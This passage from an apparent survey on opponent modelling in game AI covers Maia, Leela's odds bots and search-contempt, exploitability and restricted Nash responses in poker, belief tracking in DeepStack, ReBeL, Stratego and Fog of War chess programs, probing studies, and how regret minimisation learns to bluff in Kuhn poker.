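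Maia-3 would allow a better test because it also receives earlier positions. Researchers could give it the same position with two different histories, one in which the threat has just appeared and one in which the player has already ignored it for several moves. A higher probability of ignoring the threat in the second case would not show that the model represents a belief, since it could have learned only that players who ignore a threat tend to ignore it again. If the model does represent the player as believing the rook is safe, changing the activations that encode this belief should also change its other predictions that depend on the belief, such as whether the player will move the rook's only defender away.

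### What a player wants

There is even less evidence about goals. Nearly everyone in the training games is trying to win, as in Leela's self-play games. Players differ in their plans within a game, but the studies of Maia-2, Maia-3 and Karvonen's network did not probe for plans.

Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, wrote small programs by hand to track textbook opening strategies, such as controlling the center or attacking the weak square next to Black's king. They used the progress of each strategy to predict the next move, and this predicted intermediate players' opening moves better than Maia did. The result suggests that plans help to predict people's moves, but it doesn't show that a network would learn to represent plans, because the designers chose which ones to track.

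Models of individual players could help separate goals from habits. A model of an aggressive player might represent only that the player tends to push pieces toward the enemy king, or it might represent that the player is trying to attack the king. In a position where the attack succeeds only if a piece first retreats, a model that had learned only the habit would predict another advance, while one that represented the goal would assign a higher probability to the retreat, even if the player had rarely retreated before.

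## How do engines built to beat people differ from engines that seek perfect play?

Self-play engines such as Leela and KataGo guard against replies that weaker opponents would often miss, so they give up points against those opponents. An engine built to beat people looks for moves that score well against the mistakes people make, but an opponent who doesn't make those mistakes may exploit those moves.

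### Exploitability

Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an average score of at least v against anyone. The exploitability of a strategy σ is how far its average score falls below v against the opponent strategy τ that does it the most damage:

exploitability(σ) = v − minimum over τ of u(σ, τ)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

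| Strategy | Average score against this opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each option one-third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two-thirds of the time, otherwise rock | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

Against an opponent who favors rock, always playing paper wins the most, but it loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors. Playing rock a third of the time and paper otherwise keeps two-thirds of the winnings and cuts the worst-case average loss to a third of what it was.

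### A compromise in poker

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, looked for a similar compromise in two-player Texas Hold'em. They watched poker programs play, typically for 5 million hands, and tallied how often each one folded, called or raised in each kind of situation. From this tally, which only predicts behavior, they computed a best response and a more cautious strategy called a restricted Nash response.

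One of the programs, A60, was a failed attempt at a strategy for exploiting others. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 51 |

The best response lost to all seven other programs. The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as the equilibrium strategy did, and roughly broke even against the rest.

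Johanson and colleagues found a restricted Nash response by solving a modified game. Before each hand, chance decides whether the opponent must follow the model, with probability p, or may play freely. Only the opponent learns the outcome (*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, 2025). The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is the restricted Nash response. If p is 0, it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model. They proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model.

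In the rock-paper-scissors example, any p between 2/3 and 8/9 produces the mixture of paper and rock in the table. When p is below 2/3, the opponent can play less rock in its free rounds to bring its overall share of rock down to one-third, which leaves nothing to exploit.

A compromise can be very favorable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, report that against one opponent in a small poker game, a restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain at 6% of its exploitability. Their agent revises its opponent model between hands and computes the exploitability of each new strategy before playing it. If the figure exceeds a set budget, the agent discards the strategy. A wrong model can therefore cost it winnings but can't push its expected losses past the budget. The exact calculation is practical only in small games. (*StratFormer* (2026)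 also covers poker agents that adapt to their opponents.)

### Chess without a piece

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. According to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), even the top engines before 2023 could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds, despite their superhuman strength at ordinary chess. An engine missing its queen loses against perfect replies whatever it does, so looking for the best move against perfect replies gives it little guidance. Chinook had the same trouble choosing among drawn moves.

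The safety trade-off also disappears at the start of such a game. If the starting position is lost, v is the score for a loss, and no strategy can do worse. Every strategy then has an exploitability of zero, so the engine can set traps without risk. Traps become risky again once the human has made enough mistakes for the engine to hold a draw. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a corresponding change to Leela's odds bots, which now search more positions per move once the game is no longer objectively lost.

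### Contempt

The Leela Chess Zero team's first step, in 2023, was a setting called contempt, described in *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. The user enters the rating difference between the players, and the engine adjusts those estimates accordingly. The suggested settings for knight odds include a difference of 250 points, which would give the stronger player an expected score of about 81% in a game with equal material.

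Contempt doesn't change the network's move probabilities. The opponent's replies in the search still come from Leela, and the search still finds tactics that a weaker player would miss. Contempt therefore builds in the assumption that the opponent will make mistakes, but it doesn't predict where they will happen.

Leela's ordinary networks were also unused to missing pieces. When a bishop was missing, they evaluated positions as if it were still there, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*. In March 2024, Leela with contempt lost a knight-odds match to grandmaster David Navara, winning two games, drawing two and losing six.

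### Networks trained against imitation humans

The team then trained networks specifically for odds chess. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they further trained an existing Leela network on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong humans. The new network beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses.

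Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and runs the bots, says in the December 2025 forum discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network has needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. He adds that the imitation humans have included versions of Maia. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, says the two sides never switch colors. The network therefore learns to play one color like an engine giving odds and the other like a person.

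This changes both of the places where a self-play engine treats its opponent as a copy of itself. On the human's turn in the search, the move probabilities now forecast what a person would play. The value estimate changes too, because it comes from games against the imitation human:

v(s) ≈ E[z | s, White plays like Leela, Black plays like the imitation human]

The network now directly assigns a high value to positions that people find hard to defend. Contempt needed a search of at least 10,000 positions to work as intended, whereas the odds networks can choose reasonable moves with less searching.

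But the forecast depends on color. The networks trained with White as the stronger side, so when a bot gives odds as Black, the software must swap the colors before the network evaluates the position. The network has learned how Black plays and would presumably predict the same habits for any Black player, regardless of strength.

### Search-contempt

Searching longer normally makes an engine stronger, but in odds games it helped only up to a point. The team had to limit the bots to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Joshi removed much of this problem with search-contempt. The table compares the two kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

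| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

In ordinary play, searching more positions finds better moves for the engine but also better replies for the simulated opponent. The first effect matters more up to a few hundred positions. After that, the simulated opponent avoids traps that a real one would fall into, so the engine stops setting them. It then plays more like an ordinary strong engine, which is worse at odds games.

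Search-contempt lets only the engine's side keep improving. Wherever it is the opponent's turn, the search works normally until it has visited the position L times. It then freezes the shares of visits that each reply has received. If n(r) of the first L visits went to reply r, every later visit picks that reply with probability

P(r) = n(r)/L

The trap in the earlier example loses to one reply and wins after any other. If L is 10 and three of the first ten visits follow the right reply, search-contempt keeps following that reply 30% of the time, so the trap's value stays near 0.7 however long the search runs. In an ordinary search, the trap's value falls toward 0.

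According to Joshi, the method added about 150 rating points to the bots' performance against people online. A gain of that size raises a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 70%.

It can also backfire, as it did in one of Joshi's games of ordinary chess between two copies of the engine. With L set to 5, White could have kept the game level but instead pushed a pawn, because the network rated the resulting position at 0.004, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A proper search rated it at −0.82. The simulated opponent was too weak to find the refutation, so the engine moved into a losing position. When both sides used low values of L, far more games ended in a win for one side, as one would expect if both were taking such risks.

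The team has since modified the method, and Mcgowan explains that the bots now divide their visits between ordinary search, which prevents most such blunders, and the frozen replies, whose share grows as the search continues. A long enough search still refutes its own traps. One possible fix comes from the attack on KataGo, in which the adversary could run its victim's full search to predict each move. A human-imitating network would likewise run a separate search at each of the human's turns, without access to everything the main search had found.

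### Results against strong players

The clearest evidence that the odds networks help comes from two knight-odds matches against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. Leela scored 30% with contempt against Navara and 68% with an odds network against Awonder Liang in December 2024. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to the change of network. Benjamin then narrowly beat the bot in a January 2025 match with an hour per player, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

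Search-contempt arrived the following month. In May, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost 14–2 at knight odds. Players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version (Kaufman, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, 2025). Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds with very little time per player, and lost one at rook odds in mid-2025 (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025).

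| Date | Method | Missing piece | Opponent and starting time | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Contempt | Knight | Navara, various fast speeds | 2, 2, 6 |
| 2024 | Odds network | Knight | Lenderman, 15 minutes | 14, 2, 2 |
| December 2024 | Odds network | Knight | Liang, various fast speeds | 6, 7, 1 |
| January 2025 | Odds network | Knight | Benjamin, 60 minutes | 1, 5, 2 |
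| May 2025 | Odds network and search-contempt | Knight | Nakamura, 3 minutes | 13, 2, 1 |
| Mid-2025 | Odds network and search-contempt | Rook | Nakamura, 3 minutes | 7, 5, 2 |
| November 2025 | Odds network and search-contempt | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, 90 minutes | 18, 8, 5 |

At rook odds, the bot performed at a rating of about 2909 in fast games against top-50 grandmasters, but at 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Some of its success in fast games therefore comes from people making more mistakes when they hurry.

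In early 2026, Kaufman offered a prize to the first strong player to beat a bot that gives up its queen in return for a knight. The bot used a network trained for rook odds, but it still scored over 86% in its first 300 games, mostly against international masters, so the network's training carried over well to a different handicap. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize by 20 points to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

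### A model of people in general

Contempt represents the opponent as a single number set by hand. Search-contempt gives the simulated opponent a fixed distribution of replies in each position, including mistakes. With an ordinary network, these are the mistakes Leela would make in a very short search. An odds network makes them more human because its weights encode people's habits.

Those habits are enough for an odds network to pass part of the own-plan test, because its forecast of Black's moves differs from how the original Leela would play Black. But the network, like Maia, learned to forecast moves by imitation, and neither one's training favored representing an opponent's goal separately.

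The bots also do not seem to adapt to individual opponents. In Jerusalem, the bot valued its positions as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at those odds. When the opening had gone badly, it therefore often allowed an early draw by repetition, even against weaker players it would probably have beaten later. Its performance rating was higher against titled players, partly because they played on instead of taking these draws.

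People can take advantage of a bot that doesn't adapt. One amateur drew five of 14 games at rook odds, some by locking the pawns together and shuffling the king back and forth. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* recounts how another player kept trying sharp openings at knight odds until one worked, a line with a rook sacrifice by the 19th-century master Paul Morphy. A bot that learned from its games might have stopped allowing these lines. Developers could also train an odds network against an imitation of one particular person, like the individual models that McIlroy-Young and colleagues built from Maia.

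It is also unclear how much of the bots' skill is specific to people. Kaufman points out that a player who is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. He says the odds bots do far better than normal engines against bots trained on human games, and probably do better by a smaller but still clear margin against traditional engines. Some of what the odds networks learned must therefore be generally useful for playing from behind.

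Probing the networks could help to separate the two. Joshi and the Leela team report match results but no experiments on the odds networks' activations. An odds network and the Leela network it started from are well suited to such a test because they differ only in the extra training. Researchers could collect positions where people usually miss the best reply to a trap, and probe both networks on the engine's turn, before the trap is set. If the odds network represents what a person would do, its activations should contain the human mistake, while the original network's should contain the best reply. Replacing the mistake with the best reply in the odds network's activations should then make it less likely to set the trap. Kaufman says the queen-odds network is available for download, so anyone could try this.

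## How do agents infer what an opponent is hiding?

Maia and Leela's odds networks predict people's mistakes in positions that both players can see in full. In poker, Stratego and many other games, a player must also estimate what the opponent is hiding.

In game theory, a player's information set contains all the situations the player cannot tell apart given what it has observed. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two players who each roll two dice and show only one. The first player shows a 4 and hides a 3, and the second shows a 6 and hides a 5. The second player's information set contains six situations, one for each number the first player could be hiding. An onlooker who sees only the two open dice must consider 36 situations.

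A range adds a probability to each possibility in an information set. In poker, a player's range is a probability distribution over the private cards it may hold. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, so a range covers 1,326 possible hands.

### Reading a bet

Suppose a poker opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. It will have a strong hand and bet 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time, and have a weak hand and bet 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the time. A bet therefore raises the chance of a strong hand from 50% to 45/(45 + 15) = 75%. If the opponent doesn't bet, the chance falls to 12.5%.

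This is an application of Bayes' rule. After an action a, the probability of each hand h becomes

P(h | a) = P(h) × π(a | h) / sum over h′ of P(h′) × π(a | h′)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the opponent takes action a with hand h. The player can't observe π, so it has to assume one. If the opponent actually bluffs with 80% of its weak hands, the same bet raises the chance of a strong hand only to 53%.

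This difference can change whether a player should call. Say the pot holds 2 chips and the opponent bets 1. Calling wins 3 chips if the opponent is weak and loses 1 otherwise. Against the first opponent, calling gains an average of 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0 chips, the same as folding. Against the bluffer, it gains an average of 0.47 × 3 − 0.53 × 1 = 0.88 chips. A player with the wrong model of its opponent can therefore fold when it should call, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

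*Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to Skat, a German card game. It used models of how players act to estimate which cards everyone held. The estimates were far better than those of earlier methods and made Kermit, a leading Skat program, stronger.

Poker also involves what *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) calls recursive reasoning. What an opponent's bet reveals depends on which cards the opponent thinks the player holds, which in turn depends on what the player's own bets have revealed.

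### DeepStack stores values for the opponent's hands

DeepStack plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Between its turns, it keeps only two lists. One is its own range. The other gives, for every hand the opponent might hold, a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with it on average. Whenever DeepStack has to act, it uses these lists to compute a new strategy for the rest of the hand. It updates them by three rules:

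1. After its own action, it updates its range by Bayes' rule, using the strategy it has just computed, and takes new limits for the opponent from the same calculation.
2. After a new public card, it removes the hands that the card makes impossible from its range, and takes the limits it had computed for that card.
3. After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

The third rule is surprising, because a human player would try to read the opponent's bet. Suppose DeepStack's earlier calculation limited the opponent to an average gain of 3 chips with a strong hand and an average loss of 1 with a weak hand. If the new strategy keeps the opponent within both limits, the opponent can't profit by changing the mix of hands it bets with, so DeepStack doesn't need to know whether 75% or 53% of those bets are strong. Similarly, the guard in the cup game did equally well against every runner by standing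 by the gold two-thirds of the time.

To compute a strategy, DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and then uses a neural network to estimate each hand's value from the public cards, the pot and both players' ranges. The opponent's range in this calculation comes from DeepStack's own solution of the game, not from how this opponent has been betting.

### Public belief states

Brown and colleagues' ReBeL system tracks both players' ranges. They explain how with a modified card game. Each player has one of 52 cards, but only a referee can see them. On each turn, the player to act announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card, and both players can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card. Neither player has private information, yet the game is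 strategically identical to the ordinary version, as long as the players in that version know each other's strategies.

A situation in the referee's game is called a public belief state. It consists of the public events so far and a probability distribution over what each player may privately hold:

β = (range of player 1, range of player 2)

In the 52-card game, that is 104 probabilities. When player 1 raises, the earlier formula for reading a bet updates player 1's range, using the announced probabilities as π(a | h). Player 2's range stays the same if we ignore that the two players can't hold the same card.

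The ranges are necessary because a situation with hidden information has no single value without them. For example, a bet with a weak hand gains more if the player usually bets with strong hands, since the opponent will then tend to fold. In a two-player zero-sum game, the situation has one value under equilibrium play once both ranges are specified. ReBeL's network learns these values through self-play, much as AlphaZero's network learns the values of chess positions.

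In self-play, ReBeL has access to both players' strategies, so it can calculate the public belief state exactly. Against a person it can only estimate that state, and relying on the estimate could make it exploitable. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. A program moving second, without seeing the first player's choice, might calculate that the first player chooses rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. If it treated these estimates as exact, it could choose paper every time, and an opponent who knew this would always choose scissors.

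ReBeL avoids this problem by repeatedly revising its solution and then basing its beliefs on the strategies from a randomly chosen round of revision. Brown and colleagues proved that the resulting play is, on average, close to an equilibrium, even though ReBeL has no access to its opponent's strategy. Its range for a particular opponent may be badly wrong, but the opponent can gain very little from the error.

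*Student of Games* (2021) extended this approach to a single algorithm that also plays perfect-information games, such as chess and Go. The algorithm represents a situation by the public events and a range for each player. During a match, it uses its own range and a list of values for the opponent, as DeepStack does.

### Stratego

ReBeL's networks need an input for every hand a player could hold. This is practical in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands, but infeasible in Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways.

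Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, say that DeepMind's DeepNash has no explicit beliefs and never calculates how likely each hidden arrangement is. Its network receives the positions of the pieces, the types that each piece on either side could still be, and the last 40 moves. It learned entirely by self-play, with a training method designed to approach an equilibrium. Any further inference about hidden pieces must happen inside the network.

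Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, gave their Stratego program, Ataraxos, a separate belief network. After self-play had produced the final move network, they trained the belief network on its games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, whose true types are available in self-play. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account:

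P(x₁, x₂, … | o) = P(x₁ | o) × P(x₂ | x₁, o) × …

Here o is what Ataraxos has observed and each x is the type of one hidden piece. Predicting the types in sequence keeps the arrangement consistent. For instance, each side has only one Marshal, so once the network has assigned that type to one piece, it can't assign it to a later one.

Before each move in a match, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from the belief network. It tries its candidate moves in these arrangements, with the move network playing both sides for up to 40 moves, and favors the moves that do best on average.

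Sokota and colleagues also tested a version that assumed the opponent had arranged and moved its pieces at random. This version can still infer that a piece that has moved isn't a Bomb, since Bombs can't move. But it can't use a piece's retreat from a known Colonel as evidence that the piece is weaker.

| Version of Ataraxos | Rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Search, assuming a random opponent | 2148 |
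| Search with the learned belief network | 2218 |

Interpreting the opponent's behavior was thus worth about 70 points, although the 95% confidence intervals of the two search versions overlap slightly. Sokota and colleagues say that the belief network approximates what self-play would imply, so it interprets every opponent's behavior as if the opponent played like Ataraxos. They randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it handle unfamiliar opponents such as people.

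### Chess in the fog

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that plays this game. Obscuro stores every position consistent with its observations, usually up to a million. On each turn, it draws at most a few hundred of these positions at random, builds a game tree from them and its previous calculations, and approximates an equilibrium.

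The sampling is uniform, so a position that only a terrible opponent would have reached is as likely to be included as any other. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a model of how opponents behave would improve the sampling. *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2024) uses a neural network to weight the possible positions in a related chess variant.

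Obscuro also has to consider positions that it knows to be false. Suppose its knight attacks an enemy queen and no enemy piece can reach the knight. Obscuro can see the queen, but the opponent can't see the knight and will choose a move that makes sense if the knight is somewhere else. To predict that move, Obscuro has to analyse positions with the knight elsewhere. In those positions, the opponent would in turn wonder what Obscuro had seen, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm show two very different positions connected by nine levels of "I think that you think". Following every chain could bring in 10¹⁸ positions, so Obscuro discards a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out.

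| System | What it keeps track of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Its own range and limits on the opponent's winnings with each hand | Beat professional poker players over 44,000 hands |
| ReBeL | Both players' ranges | Beat a top poker player by 0.165 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand over 7,500 hands |
| Student of Games | Both players' ranges | Beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best program for the board game Scotland Yard |
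| DeepNash | Which types each piece could still be | Won 42 of 50 Stratego games against people online |
| Ataraxos | Arrangements drawn from a learned belief network | Beat the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss |
| Obscuro | Every possible position | Beat the top-ranked Fog of War player by 16 games to 4 |

DeepNash's record is less impressive than it looks. Sokota and colleagues say its online opponents were far below the top level and didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

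However, its weaknesses don't show that strong play requires explicit beliefs. Ataraxos, playing without search and therefore without a belief network, narrowly beat the top-ranked human over 50 games of Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained by plain self-play on a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

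### Probing for hidden cards

Networks like these may infer hidden pieces without a component designed for it. Ataraxos provides indirect evidence of this. When Sokota and colleagues trained a move network on games that started from random arrangements, it played much worse. They attribute this partly to bad assumptions about opponents' pieces that the network learned from such training.

A direct test would be to train a probe to decode an opponent's hidden pieces or cards from the network's activations. Such studies are rare, and there seems to be no published one on a recurrent agent (one that carries activations from turn to turn) in poker, Stratego, bridge, Skat or mahjong. The closest result is for a network without memory in another card game.

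In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network to play two-player Indian Rummy, in which each player tries to arrange 13 cards into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player takes either an unseen card from the deck or the visible top card of the discard pile, then discards one. The network first learned to imitate a stronger program, then trained by reinforcement learning against two simple programs. Mohan recorded 256 of the network's activations at every decision in 6,000 games and trained a linear probe on them to predict which cards the opponent held.

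| Method | Chance of scoring a held card above one not held | Share of the opponent's hand among the 13 highest-scoring cards |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 71.0% | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 74.4% | 47.2% |

The probe found about six of the opponent's 13 cards on average, and card counting found about five. Mohan concludes that the network extracts information from what the opponent picks up and discards.

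The comparison doesn't establish this, because card counting is too weak a baseline. It gives the same probability to every card that isn't visibly somewhere else. But when an opponent picks the 9 of spades from the discard pile, everyone knows the opponent holds that card until they discard it, and the network's input lists all such pickups. A probe could beat card counting just by copying that list. The input test requires a comparison with the same probe on the raw input, which Mohan did not report. Mohan also did not intervene on the network to check whether it uses the information.

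In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) probed a network trained to fill in missing parts of poker records from over two million simulated six-player hands. A nonlinear probe identified the type of hand a player had, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a linear probe. With the other players' cards hidden, another probe's estimates of a player's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with the true figures. None of these probes looked for an opponent's cards. A player's chance of winning depends heavily on their own cards and the public ones, so a network could estimate it without inferring anything from how the others bet.

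Kamel and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect hidden-card beliefs in such networks. If z stands for the hidden cards and h for the history so far, the correct forecast of the next event x is

P(x | h) = sum over z of P(x | z, h) × P(z | h)

They argue that a good predictor must therefore carry information about P(z | h), the probability of each set of hidden cards. But a network could learn the correct forecast without learning these probabilities. Say the opponent from the earlier example will bet again with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones. After the first bet, the correct forecast is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. A network that has seen thousands of similar hands can learn this 65% rate directly, without representing the opponent's cards.

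For other card games, designers have usually trained a network specifically to predict hidden cards. *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games* (2019) did this for Skat and found that predicting each card's location from the moves so far made search considerably stronger. In bridge, *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) trained a belief network to estimate from the bidding how likely each of the 52 cards is to be in a partner's hand. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also estimates the partner's cards but not the opponents', because the way the remaining 26 cards are split between the two opponents has little effect on the result. A bridge agent without a built-in estimator might likewise learn much more about its partner's hand than about its opponents'.

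The mahjong program Suphx (2020) improved much faster when it trained with the help of an "oracle" agent that could see everybody's tiles. This training may have taught Suphx to infer hidden tiles, or only to choose better moves.

Ataraxos would be a good subject for a stricter test, since its code is public. Researchers could train one probe on the move network's activations and another on its input, both to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. The belief network would show roughly how much a network can infer from the same observations. If the move network relies on an estimate of an unknown piece's type, changing that estimate in its activations from "probably a Miner" to "probably the Marshal" should make Ataraxos less likely to attack the piece with its Colonel.

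### What the opponent holds and what the opponent believes

Game researchers call an agent's estimate of the hidden cards its "belief", which is easy to confuse with an estimate of what the opponent believes. Whether the opponent holds an ace is a fact about the world, like the location of the gold in the cup game. Mohan's probe and Ataraxos's belief network both concern facts of this kind. Guessing hidden cards perfectly would show that an agent is good at drawing conclusions from behavior, but it wouldn't be belief attribution.

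To attribute a belief, the agent must represent how things look from the other side. Suppose a player with a weak hand bets, and its strategy is to bet 90% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones. An opponent who knows this strategy will think that the player has a strong hand with probability 75%. The player knows its hand is weak, but its own range, as DeepStack and ReBeL calculate it, is also 75% strong. Their own ranges therefore describe what a well-informed observer would believe about their cards, separately from what the cards are. (The opponent can refine this further by ruling out the cards in its own hand.)

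Obscuro represents the other side's view when it analyses positions that it knows to be false. Ataraxos has a simpler version in its input, which lists how likely each of its own pieces is to be of each type from the opponent's point of view, assuming random play. In all four systems, designers supplied these representations or the rules for calculating them, so they say little about what training produces by itself. (Bluffing might be a sign that training produces them too, but it has other possible explanations.)

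The built-in representations also describe an ideal opponent. A public belief state is computed as if every player saw the public events and knows the strategies behind them. If a poker player looks at her phone and misses ReBeL's bet, she will still think ReBeL is 50% likely to have a strong hand, while the public belief state moves to 75%. She is in the same position as Sally, who was away when the marble was moved. ReBeL could represent her mistake only if its designers had modeled the bet as an event that a player can miss.

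## Does bluffing show that an agent models its opponent's beliefs?

A poker player bluffs by betting with a weak hand in the hope that an opponent with a better one will fold. People naturally describe this as making the opponent think the hand is strong. Poker programs built without any human text also bluff. Kuhn poker uses only three cards, so we can work out exactly what a good bluff requires.

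### A bluff with the worst card

The deck consists of a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts 1 chip in the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 either checks or bets 1 chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check or bet, and player 1 must fold or call if player 2 bets. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 chips if a bet was called and 1 chip otherwise.

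*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the game's equilibrium strategies. Player 1 has one for each number a from 0 to 1/3. Player 1 opens with a bet with probability a when holding the Jack and 3a when holding the King, and never bets first with the Queen. Facing a bet, player 2 always calls with the King, never calls with the Jack, and calls with the Queen a third of the time.

Suppose player 1 holds the Jack. Player 2 is equally likely to hold the Queen or the King. If q is the probability that the Queen calls, a bluff earns on average

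1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × [q × (−2) + (1 − q) × 1] = −1/2 − 3q/2

With q = 1/3, this is −1. Checking the Jack also loses 1 chip, because player 1 either loses the showdown or folds to a bet. Bluffing and checking are therefore equally good.

Suppose player 2 holds the Queen and faces a bet. Player 1 bets the King three times as often as the Jack, so the chance that player 1 holds the Jack is a/(a + 3a) = 1/4. Calling earns 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−2) = −1 on average, the same as folding.

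If player 2 called with the Queen less than a third of the time, player 1 could gain by bluffing with every Jack. If player 1 bet more than one Jack for every three Kings, player 2 could gain by calling with every Queen. But player 1 can also play perfectly without ever opening with a bet, so a lack of bluffs, like good play, reveals little about its model of the opponent.

### How a table of numbers learns to bluff

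Most strong poker programs have found such frequencies by counterfactual regret minimization. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, used a version of it to build Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. The algorithm plays against itself and keeps a table with a row for each decision, such as "holding the Jack, nobody has acted". In each round, it calculates how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy did, and adds the difference to a running total, R, called the action's regret. In the next round, it picks each action x with probability

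max(R(x), 0) / sum over y of max(R(y), 0)

In round 1 of Kuhn poker, both players act at random. Betting with the Jack earns −0.5 on average, because player 2 folds half the time. Checking earns −1.25, because player 1 sometimes calls a bet with a Jack that can't win. The random strategy earns −0.875 on average, so the regret is 0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. Player 1 therefore bluffs with every Jack in round 2.

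If both players update at the same time, player 2 has learned to call with every Queen and every King. Bluffing now loses 2 chips and checking loses 1. Since the current strategy always bluffs, the regret for bluffing stays the same and the regret for checking rises by 1. The totals become 0.375 for bluffing and 0.625 for checking, so player 1 bluffs 37.5% of the time in round 3.

The frequencies keep shifting as each side reacts to the other, but their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, as *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) explains.

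### Where the opponent's belief could be

A bluff can work only through what the opponent concludes from the bet, so many people think a bluffer must model the opponent's beliefs. Perolat and colleagues quote the mathematician John von Neumann, who said that real life consists partly of "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) similarly argues that when players hide which team they are on, agents must model what other players believe about them, because an action may expose a player only if the others know what that player could see.

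The finished table for Kuhn poker has no entry for player 2's beliefs. The row for the Jack contains only a probability of betting and a probability of checking. The formula for the value of a bluff depends on q, how often player 2 calls with the Queen, but not on why player 2 calls. Predicting the opponent's behavior is therefore enough to decide whether to bluff.

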